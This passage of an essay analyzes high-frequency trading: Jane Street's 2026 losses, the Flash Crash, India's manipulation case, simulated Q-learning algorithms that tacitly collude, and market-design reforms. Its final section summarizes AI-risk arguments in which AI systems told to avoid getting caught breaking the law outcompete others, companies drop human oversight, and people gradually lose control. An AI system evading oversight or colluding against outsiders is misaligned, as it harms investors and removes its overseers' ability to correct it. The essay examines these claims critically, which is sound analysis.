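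Jane Street's largest known position was its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund made concentrated bets on AI stocks with borrowed money. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by eFinancialCareers, Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion, and its stake had grown to $10 billion earlier in the year. In July, AI stocks fell sharply. The fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and it sold most of its public shares to the hedge fund company Citadel.

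Jane Street lost up to $7 billion on the stake, which is consistent with the fund's own results. *24-year-old hedge fund genius still seeking older soul mate* (Butcher) reports that the fund lost 67% in July, which would be $6.7 billion on a $10 billion holding. An early Reuters story, *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026), attributed Jane Street's whole July loss to the fund. That can't be right if the stake was never worth much more than $10 billion.

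Accounts differ on the other $8 billion. The Wall Street Journal attributed it to Jane Street reducing its risk in other AI-related stocks. Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures*, which summarizes a later Reuters report, adds that Jane Street also lost money on Asian shares outside AI. Several large semiconductor and memory stocks fell by about half during the month. Many of the losing positions had been among the firm's best trades in the previous quarter.

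These positions were in different countries and industries, and one was a stake in a fund with its own manager, so they appeared diversified. In July they fell together, and that kind of correlation removes most of the benefit of trading in many markets.

Jane Street usually hedges with put options, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It told staff that these helped less than usual because prices fell gradually. The options it held aren't public.

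Suppose a firm owns a share worth $100 and every Monday buys a one-week put, an option to sell the share at 10% below that day's price. If the share falls to $60 overnight, the firm can still sell it for $90, so it loses only $10 plus the price of the option. If the share instead falls by 12% a week for four weeks, it also ends at about $60, but each put covers only the part of that week's fall beyond 10%. The four puts pay $6.67 in total, and the firm loses about $33 plus the price of the four options, which usually become more expensive as the market gets more volatile.

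Press reports agree that Jane Street still had more than $40 billion in net trading revenue after its $15 billion loss in July, but they disagree about the period this total covers. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) and Sen both give it as the total for 2026 so far. *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives the same period, specifying that the total runs through July and includes the loss. *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), gives it as the total for the past year.

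The figure is for 2026 to date. The Chinese article attributes its account to Reuters, and Sen's Reuters story uses the phrase "year to date". The confusion may have come from a phrase like eFinancialCareers' "in the year to Friday", which can mean either since January or over the past twelve months.

Jane Street earned $16.1 billion in the first quarter. To have $40 billion left after losing $15 billion in July, it must have earned about $39 billion in the second quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. The total would then have peaked at around $55 billion in late June and fallen by 27%, close to the 25% fall that the firm reported to its staff. This comparison is not decisive, because a rolling twelve-month total would have fallen by about 30%, which is also close to 25%.

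Second-quarter revenue of $39 billion would be about twice what Hudson River and Citadel Securities earned together, whereas Jane Street's revenue in 2025 was only 1.6 times theirs. The difference suggests that much of Jane Street's second-quarter revenue came from gains on positions like those that fell in July. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) had reported in April that stakes in private companies were lifting the firm's profits. The July loss therefore partly reversed gains that Jane Street had counted as revenue a few weeks earlier.

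After the losses, Turner Batty, a partner, told staff that the firm had closed "a significant portion" of its risk in the areas where it had lost money and had reduced risk in other strategies. He said the firm was more selective because the losses were recent, even though its trading capital had grown a lot during the year.

Outsiders can't easily check how far the cuts went. *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal* (Chittum, 2026) describes what looks like the opposite. But US investors' quarterly filings leave out short positions, and a market maker often buys shares to offset options it has sold. Jane Street could therefore have doubled its Nvidia shares without betting more on Nvidia.

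The case casts some doubt on the view that central risk control and human judgment explain Jane Street's success, because the firm had both, as well as far more time to act than Knight did. Order limits and automatic shutdowns are good at stopping a malfunctioning program, but they don't help much in deciding whether a stake that has quadrupled in value has become too large. People have to decide that, and they are likely to be least cautious when a position has just made them a lot of money.

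Good judgment also made the earlier gains, and the firm remained well ahead for the year, so one case can't settle the matter. A firm's judgment will look excellent or poor depending on whether the evaluation ends in June or July. By Batty's account, the losses came from larger positions that the firm held for longer, while the short-term trading that software carries out did well throughout.

### Does competition favor caution or risk-taking?

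Suppose ten cautious firms and ten bold firms start with equal capital. Each cautious firm grows by 20% every year. Each bold firm grows by 40% in a normal year but has a 10% chance each year of losing 80% of its capital.

After five years, 59% of the bold firms will not have had a bad year. Each of these will have 5.4 times its original capital, compared with 2.5 times for a cautious firm. On average, the six largest firms in the industry will therefore all be bold, and anyone who studied only the leaders would conclude that boldness works. Over longer periods, the result reverses. After ten years, a bold firm that has had one bad year has 4.1 times its original capital, while a cautious firm has 6.2 times.

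High-frequency trading is about two decades old, so there has been time for only a few rare disasters. Past results don't show whether the leading firms that have never had one are well run or have taken large risks and been lucky so far.

The severity of bad years matters as much as their frequency. With these numbers, the bold firms grow faster even in the long run unless they lose more than 70% of their capital in a bad year. Competition in the model therefore favors risk-taking unless the possible losses come close to ruin.

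Competition has done little to remove the risk-takers in the cases of Jane Street and Situational Awareness. Jane Street's loss appears to have been survivable. It was smaller than the firm's gains earlier in the year, and investors still bought its bonds. On the evidence to August, taking the risk had been profitable. Situational Awareness took much more risk and came much closer to failing, yet Butcher reports that it was still up 88% for the year at the end of September. It increased its staff from eight to 30 between June and November.

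Citadel had capital to spare when the fund needed to sell, and it bought the fund's shares at a discount of about 10%, according to 证券时报. Citadel's flagship fund had gained only about 0.45% in July before the deal and finished the month up 5.9%. A cautious firm can therefore profit from the mistakes of others, as long as it keeps enough capital available. Hudson River, which also spends heavily on AI, did not expect a loss like Jane Street's in the third quarter, so a firm could evidently profit from the volatile markets of 2026 without taking a similar loss.

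Lenders may come to punish risk-taking more than rivals do. In September 2026 the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were asking banks about their exposure to firms such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities, especially how much it changes within a day, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks' trading-firm exposures*. JPMorgan had already stopped lending to Situational Awareness. If banks demand more collateral from firms that hold large positions for a long time, those firms will pay for their risks even in years when nothing goes wrong.

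## Whether the winning firms benefit other investors, and how market rules change who wins

Speed, computing power and capital help explain why some trading firms earn more than others, but they don't show whether anyone else benefits from those firms. A firm can profit by giving investors something they want, such as a cheaper trade, or by taking money from traders who react more slowly.

Suppose a market maker quotes a one-cent spread on a share whose best spread was previously two cents. An investor who buys 1,000 shares pays $5 less, and the firm earns some money in return. Now suppose another firm beats its rivals to a stale quote by a microsecond and gains $100 at the expense of whoever posted the quote. The price becomes accurate a microsecond sooner, which is worth almost nothing to someone who will hold the share for years.

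The $100 only moves from one trader to another, so the waste comes from what firms spend to win it. In the simple race model, firms spend the whole prize on equipment and engineers to make them faster, and those resources could have produced something useful elsewhere. If the firms kept the money instead, their gain would offset what investors lose.

### Cheaper trading and the cost of the race

Even critics of the speed race accept that computers made trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues describe a clear, measurable fall in trading costs since electronic markets replaced trading floors. High-frequency firms contributed to this where they competed to quote prices. On Canada's Alpha exchange, for example, spreads narrowed after the first few of these firms arrived.

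The timing of the fall in trading costs weakens the case that the race for speed benefited other investors. Most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the fastest firms spent heavily on microwave links, so that spending can't have caused it. Costs had less room to fall afterward, partly because a spread can't be narrower than one tick, so the spending may have had some benefit that is hard to see.

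Defenders also argue that these firms make prices more accurate. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied every account that traded S&P 500 futures on four days in May 2010. It classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold all day while holding little, and called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders. On the first three days, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick, or about $2 on a contract of about $50,000, in the second after these traders were net buyers. Most of the rise was still there 20 seconds later.

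These accounts normally did about 34% of the buying that executed immediately at the best offer. When the offer price rose, they had bought 58% of the last 100 contracts at the old price, but they bought only 15% of the first 100 at the new one. The market traded about 100 contracts a second, so they were usually ahead of the price by roughly a second. Their buying helped move the price in the right direction, but whoever sold them those last contracts at the old price sold too cheaply.

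Aquilina and colleagues attribute 31% of all price impact in London to races. Price impact is how far the price moves against the owner of a quote after someone trades on it. Races cost investors an estimated half a basis point or so, which is too small for most of them to notice but adds up to billions of dollars a year. This estimate supports neither the writer Michael Lewis, who called the market "rigged", nor the lobbyist for high-frequency traders who called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth".

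Quoting is therefore the part of the business most likely to benefit other investors, and much of that benefit seems to come from the first few competitors. Beyond that, extra speed mostly determines which firm earns the profit. A firm's revenue doesn't show how much it earned from useful quoting and how much from being faster than its rivals, and in London the firms that won the most races mainly traded against quotes posted by others.

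### What the fastest firms did in the Flash Crash

Investors most need someone to trade with when everyone else is selling. On May 6, 2010, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders doubled their volume, the algorithm sold twice as fast.

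In the next 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, and prices fell rapidly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency accounts bought at first, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Investors who were building up or reducing a position over the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Other traders bought most of the excess. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs, who sold shares as they bought futures, and those sales carried the pressure into the stock market.

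Shortly before 2:45:28, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price fell significantly further. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

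Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the firms had behaved differently that afternoon by measuring how each group's holdings moved with prices from second to second. This relationship didn't change significantly for the high-frequency accounts while prices fell, but it did for the slower market makers. The high-frequency accounts' share of trading volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume had more than doubled, so they still traded at least two-thirds more contracts than on an ordinary day.

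This seems to contradict reports that many firms' systems switched themselves off during the crash, but those reports cover the whole market, including shares, while the study covers one futures contract. The researchers also had records only of completed trades, so they couldn't see quotes that firms canceled, and a modest change would be hard to detect in just 13 minutes.

The evidence suggests that the fastest firms neither started the crash nor did much to stop it. As on other days, they held small positions and sold them quickly. This protects a firm from large losses, and it works well for investors when buyers and sellers arrive a few seconds apart. To absorb the whole imbalance, the high-frequency accounts would have needed to hold more than eight times their largest combined position. No rule required the firms to keep buying, and capital kept ready for such a day would earn them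 little on other days.

### India's case against Jane Street

In the Flash Crash, high-frequency trading firms provided less help than investors needed. India's securities regulator, SEBI, accuses Jane Street of moving prices to profit from traders who relied on those prices, which would be worse. Jane Street denies the accusation.

SEBI became interested in Jane Street because of news reports in April 2024 about a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options without permission. SEBI set out its findings in an interim order in July 2025, which appears in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

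The case mainly concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and options on the index that expired every week. A call option gains value when the index rises and a put option when it falls. On expiry days, trading in the options was much larger than trading in the shares. On January 17, 2024, it was 353 times as large, after adjusting for how strongly each option responds to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. Someone with enough money could therefore try to move the index by trading the shares and profit from the options.

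SEBI describes the firm's trading that day as follows:

1. **The open.** The index opened at 46,574, about 3% below the previous close, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank.
2. **9:15 to 11:47.** Jane Street bought a net 43.7 billion rupees (about $525 million) of the bank shares and their futures. In most of the shares it accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading. SEBI says this supported the index, making calls more expensive and puts cheaper.
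3. **The same period.** The firm sold calls and bought puts, adding a bet against the index equivalent to 321 billion rupees.
4. **11:49 to 15:30.** It sold almost all the shares and futures it had bought. The index closed at 46,064, and the firm made 7.35 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

The new options position was 7.3 times as large as the purchases of shares and futures. A 1% fall in the index would have lost the firm about 0.44 billion rupees on the purchases and earned it about 3.2 billion on the new options, assuming the options' sensitivity to the index stayed constant. The firm could therefore afford to lose money on the shares, and SEBI argues that it accepted this loss in order to move the index.

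A firm can lose on one side of a trade for legitimate reasons. An arbitrageur who buys cheap shares and sells expensive options often loses on one and gains more on the other, and this brings the two prices back into line. But the two sides of an arbitrage should be about the same size, and here their sizes were very different. If SEBI is right, the firm profited by making the index less accurate. But if the firm would have made the same share trades without the options, its trading may have been legitimate and even useful.

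SEBI's measure of price impact is less convincing than the mismatch in size. For each purchase, SEBI subtracted the price of the previous trade from the price Jane Street paid, and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares, the total was +1,653 rupees for Jane Street and −1,659 for everyone else, even though the share cost only about 1,000 rupees and fell by 6.45 during the period.

Such totals can arise without any lasting effect on the price. Suppose buyers always pay 1,000.05 rupees, sellers always accept 1,000.00, and the two alternate 10,000 times. The buyers' total is +500 rupees and the sellers' is −500, although the price has only moved back and forth by 0.05 rupees. The measure therefore shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not where the index would have been if the firm had stayed out.

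SEBI found this pattern on 15 days and a second pattern, heavy trading near the close, on three others. It chose nearly all of these days from the 30 on which the firm had made the most from Bank Nifty options between January 2023 and March 2025. That is a sensible way to look for misconduct, and SEBI stresses that profit alone doesn't prove it. But days chosen this way can't show how often the firm traded the same way and lost money.

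The sums are large even for Jane Street. It made about $4.3 billion in India in just over two years, according to Fortune (2025). SEBI put the unlawful part at 48.4 billion rupees, about $500 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, and barred the firm from trading until it deposited that amount in escrow. Under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), most of the restrictions ended once the firm made the deposit, though the exchanges had to keep monitoring its positions.

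Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, where its lawyer argued that the bank shares rose and fell regardless of its trades, and that some rose while it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm has also told the tribunal that earlier inquiries by SEBI and the exchange found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

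The appeal has so far been about documents. Jane Street wants full order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says it has already handed over everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse them of colluding. The tribunal reserved its decision on October 21, 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and no ruling had been reported by early December. SEBI was still investigating, so the allegations remained unproven. The firm was free to trade in India again but had not resumed as of early October.

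### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Whatever the tribunal decides, people at Jane Street chose the firm's strategies and can be asked to explain them. Learning algorithms might take money from other investors without anyone having planned it. This happened in the simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), where algorithms came to earn more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

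The researchers first worked out in a model how informed traders could collude, then replaced the traders with algorithms that learn by trial and error. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 trading game. In that game, informed traders know something about an asset's true value, and their orders move the price toward it, so they reveal more of their information the more they trade.

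The algorithms use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the long-run profit from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After every round it updates the entry it has just used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *ρ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit from the round, *s*′ is the new situation, *α* sets how fast the algorithm learns and *ρ* sets how much weight it gives future profit. The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available next, and nothing in the formula refers to cooperation. The algorithm mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another.

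One way the algorithms sustain high profits is with a price-trigger strategy. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. The table shows what happens in one round if both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by A and B | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 (both hold back) | $0.60 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
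| 40 and 40 (both compete) | $0.80 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 45 and 30 (A breaks ranks) | $0.75 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

A gains $2.25 by breaking the arrangement once. But B can see that the price rose by 75 cents instead of 60. If B responds by competing in the next two rounds, A loses $2 in each and would have done better to hold back. Other investors lose from the arrangement because the price reflects only half of what the traders know, compared with two-thirds under competition.

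This works only if a trader can tell from the price that a rival has bought more. Random trading by others can hide the rival's buying. Dou and colleagues found the price-trigger pattern when this noise was low and enough of the other investors paid little attention to information.

In the second mechanism, algorithms can abandon aggressive trades after a bad result, without needing to punish one another. Suppose an aggressive trade earns $10 on average with a standard deviation of $30, while a cautious trade earns $8 with a standard deviation of $5. If an algorithm tries each once and never returns to the one that did worse, it will reject the aggressive trade 47% of the time and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. If several algorithms drop aggressive trades for the same reason, they all trade less and earn more.

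Real trading algorithms may not collude as the simulated ones do. The simulated algorithms play the same game until their behavior settles, whereas real markets change and firms keep altering their methods. Firms also train many strategies on past data, in which rivals can't respond, so an algorithm could hardly learn from it that rivals will punish it for competing harder. A new firm could also disrupt collusion by entering and trading aggressively. Revenue per krona traded fell by more than half at high-frequency firms in Sweden between 2010 and 2014, which looks like competition, although that was before machine learning became common in the industry.

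These objections count most against the price-trigger mechanism. Over-pruning requires only that firms learn in similar ways from noisy results, which becomes more plausible as more of them adopt the same techniques. The simulations are good evidence that this kind of collusion can arise, but they don't measure how often it does.

The columnist Aaron Brown argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement. Investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called, but the distinction matters for regulators because laws against price-fixing generally require proof that firms agreed. In this case, a regulator would find no agreement.

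### Auctions that take the value out of speed

Whether a trait pays depends on how a market works, and exchanges and regulators can change that. Budish, Cramton and Shim, who developed the race model, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps ten times a second. They would work like this:

1. For a tenth of a second, the exchange collects new orders and cancellations without executing or displaying them.
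2. It then finds the single price at which the most shares can trade.
3. Everyone who trades in that auction gets the same price.
4. Orders that don't trade can wait for the next auction.

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $45.00 when news raises their value to $45.10. In continuous trading, the first firm to react buys them at $45.00 and gains $100. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. Even if it doesn't cancel in time, all the firms that saw the news bid in the same auction. A bid of $45.05 beats a bid of $45.00, and a bid of $45.09 beats both, so competition pushes the price close to $45.10 and the market maker loses little or nothing.

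Speed still matters if news arrives just before an auction closes. But with 100,000 microseconds between auctions, a firm with a 5-microsecond lead benefits only if the news arrives in one particular 5-microsecond window, which happens about once in 20,000 times. Firms would therefore have much less reason to pay for a small lead. Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of a 17% saving for investors assumes a reform of this kind.

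Batch auctions would favor firms that estimate values accurately over those that merely act first. They wouldn't end arms races, because firms could spend money on computing power instead of speed. But better predictions might at least make prices more informative, which a microsecond's lead doesn't do.

Real markets offer only a rough test. The Taiwan Stock Exchange long used auctions throughout the day, most recently every five seconds, and switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Markets were in turmoil at the start of the pandemic, so a simple comparison of trading costs before and after the switch would be misleading. In Europe, Cboe has offered auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second since 2015, but they run alongside continuous trading, where firms can still compete on speed.

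### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange keeps continuous trading but delays some messages. If it delays every message equally, the same firm wins the race. A 350-microsecond delay, for example, holds back both an order to hit a stale quote and the message cancelling that quote, without changing which arrives first. The delay protects a quote only if the quote can be changed without the delay.

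The US exchange IEX makes it harder for fast firms to trade at stale prices. It delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of optical fiber about 60 kilometers long. Its own computers face no delay when they update orders whose owners have asked for a price that follows the wider market. By the time a fast firm's order gets through the coil, the exchange has usually updated those prices.

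Other exchanges have tried to delay only orders that would trade immediately, which gives market makers extra time to cancel their quotes. Aquilina and colleagues list several such proposals that regulators had to rule on. The table shows the outcomes for four of them and also includes a Canadian exchange that introduced a delay in 2015.

| Exchange | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEX | 350 microseconds on incoming orders | SEC approval in 2016; typically 2% to 3% of US share trading since |
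| Chicago Stock Exchange | 350 microseconds on orders that trade immediately | Never took effect |
| Cboe EDGA | 4 milliseconds on orders that trade immediately | SEC rejection in 2020 |
| ICE Futures | 3 milliseconds on orders that trade immediately, in gold and silver | No objection from the US futures regulator in 2019 |
| Alpha, Canada | 1 to 3 milliseconds at random, with an exemption for some quotes | In use from 2015 |

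A one-sided delay has a drawback for investors. If an investor sends orders to several exchanges at once to buy a large number of shares, market makers on the exchange with the delay can see the trades elsewhere and cancel their quotes before the investor's order arrives. Their quotes therefore look better than they are. Researchers disagree about whether Alpha's delay raised trading costs across Canada. The SEC rejected Cboe's plan because the exchange had not shown that the plan was fair to the traders it would slow down.

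A one-sided delay favors market makers over snipers, even market makers who would otherwise be too slow. IEX's design favors investors who let the exchange manage their prices. But IEX has only a small share of trading, which shows that protection from sniping hasn't been enough to draw most traders away from its rivals.

### Why exchanges keep selling speed

If batch auctions would save investors money, an exchange that adopted them should attract business. Budish, Lee and Shim argue that exchanges haven't switched because they would lose their profits on colocation and fast data, which are valuable only because traders race each other.

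Suppose two exchanges each earn $10 million a year by selling speed. If one adopts batch auctions, it wins most of the trading and earns $15 million, while the other earns nothing. The second then adopts them too. Now neither can sell speed, competition holds down their trading fees, and each earns $2 million.

If copying takes a year, the first exchange earns $15 million and then $2 million a year for nine years, or $33 million over a decade. It would have earned $100 million by not changing its system. A new exchange has no existing revenue from speed to lose, so $33 million might tempt it, but it has to pay for the new system and persuade regulators to allow it. It may also expect a larger rival to copy the idea before it can recover its costs.

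This suggests that regulators may not need to impose batch auctions on everyone. They could instead make approval cheaper, or bar rivals for a few years from copying a new design. With three years of protection, the first exchange in the example would earn $59 million, which is still too little to tempt an established exchange but much more attractive to a newcomer.

Exchanges may also have trouble selling speed fairly. SEBI's cases against India's National Stock Exchange concerned allegations that some brokers had received faster market access than others. The Supreme Court closed the cases in September 2026 after a settlement of about 15 billion rupees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Closes SEBI's Pleas Against NSE After Rs 1,500-Crore Settlement* (2026).

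### Rules that change which firms survive

Regulators can also change how much competition rewards caution. Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to check orders automatically before sending them. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital over its missing controls, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty, a small fraction of what the accident had cost.

Without a rule, a firm that installs such checks loses some races to firms that don't, because a check takes time. Suppose a check adds one microsecond, and two otherwise equal firms each have reaction times with a standard deviation of 2 microseconds. If only one firm installs the check, its share of races falls from 50% to 36%. If the races are worth $45 an hour in total, that firm gives up about $6 an hour to prevent an accident that may never happen. If a rule makes both firms install the check, each wins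 half the races again, and the careful firm no longer loses money to its rival.

**Position limits** change which strategies are worth trying. From October 2025, SEBI capped a trader's net position in index options during the day at the equivalent of 50 billion rupees. By late morning on January 17, 2024, Jane Street's bet against the Bank Nifty had reached 394 billion. Under the cap, a trader who bought as many shares and futures as Jane Street did would lose 0.44 billion rupees on them if the index fell 1%, and would earn at most about 0.5 billion on options. Pushing the index this way would hardly be worth the risk. The cap also limits honest arbitrage and hedging, so it could make option prices less accurate.

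Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a **kill switch**, which stops a faulty program from adding to its losses. The firm still owns whatever the program has already bought. If someone had stopped SMARS within a minute, Knight would still have had to sell its unwanted shares, but it would have had far fewer of them.

A control that stops a firm's trading can protect that firm but make the market more fragile if many firms use it at once. When prices fall sharply, every firm that switches off removes its buy orders, so the next sale pushes the price down further. An exchange-wide pause avoids this because nobody can trade during it, and firms can place new orders before trading resumes. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause was enough for buyers of S&P 500 futures to return.

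## What trading firms can show about organizations run by AI

A kill switch is useful only if someone outside the program can press it and then decide what to do next. Several writers on AI risk expect competition to leave fewer people able to do this. They argue that companies will hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals that do. Trading firms handed their fastest decisions to algorithms years ago, so they look like a natural test of this argument.

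### What writers on AI risk expect

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks also argues that selection will favor "selfish" systems, by which he means systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

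Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a hypothetical story. Companies at first check an AI system's work carefully, but after months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. Later they give such systems open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Systems told not to get caught breaking the law outperform systems told never to break it, because they have more options. The story mentions securities trading only as one of the things companies already use AI for. As evidence that competition erodes safety, Hendrycks cites AI's move from chess programs with rules that people could inspect to systems that their own developers don't fully understand.

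In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) makes an argument that depends less on what any one AI system is like. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

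In Critch's main story, companies that don't use AI to make management decisions fall behind. The most automated companies start trading with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. People already depend on these companies for basic needs by the time they want to stop them. In another version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter countries give way. All three versions end with human extinction. He concludes that making particular AI systems safe may not be enough unless someone also weakens the competitive pressure.

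Critch worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, but he doesn't use any real trading firm as evidence in his stories. He notes that competition probably works differently in different industries. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, adds that the structure of a market, including its monopolies and regulation, explains such failures better than the conduct of particular firms. The speed race fits that view because it depends on exchanges processing orders one at a time.

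Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Companies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, and that incentive weakens as AI takes over the work. The researchers expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies without it. They mention trading as one of the few kinds of decision that people have already delegated to algorithms. They describe markets too fast for people to take part in as a future possibility, but competition to trade on stale quotes has been too fast for people for more than a decade.

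These writers claim that competition rewards companies for removing people from decisions, and that people then lose control of the companies. The two claims need separate tests because the first could be true without the second. A heavily automated company can outperform its rivals and still pay its profits to its owners, as the leading trading firms do.

### The argument and its first three premises

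Call an organization AI-run if AI makes most of its decisions by consequence as well as by count, including decisions about budgets and staff. The argument from trading firms to AI-run organizations has four premises:

1. Algorithms make most of these firms' decisions.
2. Competition among the firms sorts them by their traits.
3. Outsiders can identify the traits that competition favors.
4. The conditions that produced this result would also hold for AI-run organizations.

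If all four are true, the traits that have paid off in trading are the ones to expect in AI-run organizations.

People still choose a trading firm's strategies, divide its capital and hire its staff, so its success could be due to them or to its software. This limits what trading firms can show about organizations run by AI, but they can still show what happens to decisions that software makes too fast for anyone to approve one by one. Many of the programs are simple, but that matters little because competition rewards results.

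Hendrycks's three conditions clearly hold among trading firms. Firms' reaction times differ greatly, a firm's revenue one month helps predict its revenue the next, and the fastest firms trade the most. But large firms seldom close, so much of the industry's change may come from firms altering their own methods rather than from some firms replacing others.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, separates the two processes. If *z* is the value of a trait in each firm and *w* is the factor by which the firm grows, the average value of the trait changes by

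Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The first term is selection, and the second is change within firms. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and people approve 10% of decisions at one and 30% at the other. The first grows by 20% while the second stays the same size, and both halve the share of decisions that people approve. The average share, weighted by firm size, falls from 20% to 9.5%. Selection accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the fall, and changes within the firms account for the other 9.5.

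Managers copying one another could thus remove people from most of an industry's decisions, even if hardly any company lost business by keeping them. Anyone who wants to slow automation has reason to care whether copying or selection drives it. A company that keeps people involved gives up little if the cause is mainly copying, but shrinks if selection is strong. GETCO's falling share of US stock trading shows that a trading firm can lose business fast, but nobody has measured how much of the industry's automation came from firms losing business to competitors.

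Of the traits that competition might favor in trading firms, only relative speed has causal evidence behind it, from seven cases in Stockholm. A lead of a few microseconds would be useless to a supermarket, but a more general pattern may carry over. Trading firms spent heavily on what the market's rules rewarded, even when it was worth almost nothing to investors. To predict what competition will favor in AI-run organizations, it would make sense to start with what their markets reward.

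Trading firms are a poor test of the traits that worry Hendrycks most, such as a tendency for AI systems to keep themselves running in ways that harm people. A trading algorithm stays in use only while its owners think it makes them money, so competition can favor algorithms that take money from other traders, but not ones that take it from their owners. The accusations against Jane Street in India and the simulated algorithms that learned to hold back both involve harm to outsiders.

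### Would a retailer or a logistics company face the same conditions?

The fourth premise is the weakest. The table compares six conditions that trading firms work under with those of two imaginary AI-run companies.

| Condition in trading | AI-run retailer | AI-run logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| A score in money every day | For prices, but not for reputation | For deliveries, but not for long-term upkeep |
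| Opponents that are also machines | Rivals' pricing software, but mostly human shoppers | Rivals' bidding software, but often human customers |
| Prizes for rank | Where a website sends most buyers to one seller | Where the lowest bidder wins a load |
| Human owners who keep the profit and can switch the system off | At first, but stopping is costly | At first, but stopping is costly |
| Close regulation of automated decisions | Mostly absent | Mainly for safety |
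| Software that doesn't decide on hiring, capital or survival | No | No |

A trading firm can learn quickly which methods work. If a method's average daily gain is *s* times the standard deviation of its daily gains, the average takes about (2/*s*)² days to reach two standard errors above zero. That is 400 days at the median Swedish firm's ratio of 0.10, and about eight days at 0.70, the ratio for firms near the top.

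A retailer can test prices almost as quickly as a trading firm can test a strategy, by showing different prices to thousands of shoppers. But if its AI saves money by leaving shops short of staff, customers may take years to leave, and understaffing will look like the better choice at first. A logistics company that postpones truck maintenance has the same problem. Competition among such companies could reward an AI system for decisions that will turn out badly, because the costs arrive late. This happens less often with trades that last seconds.

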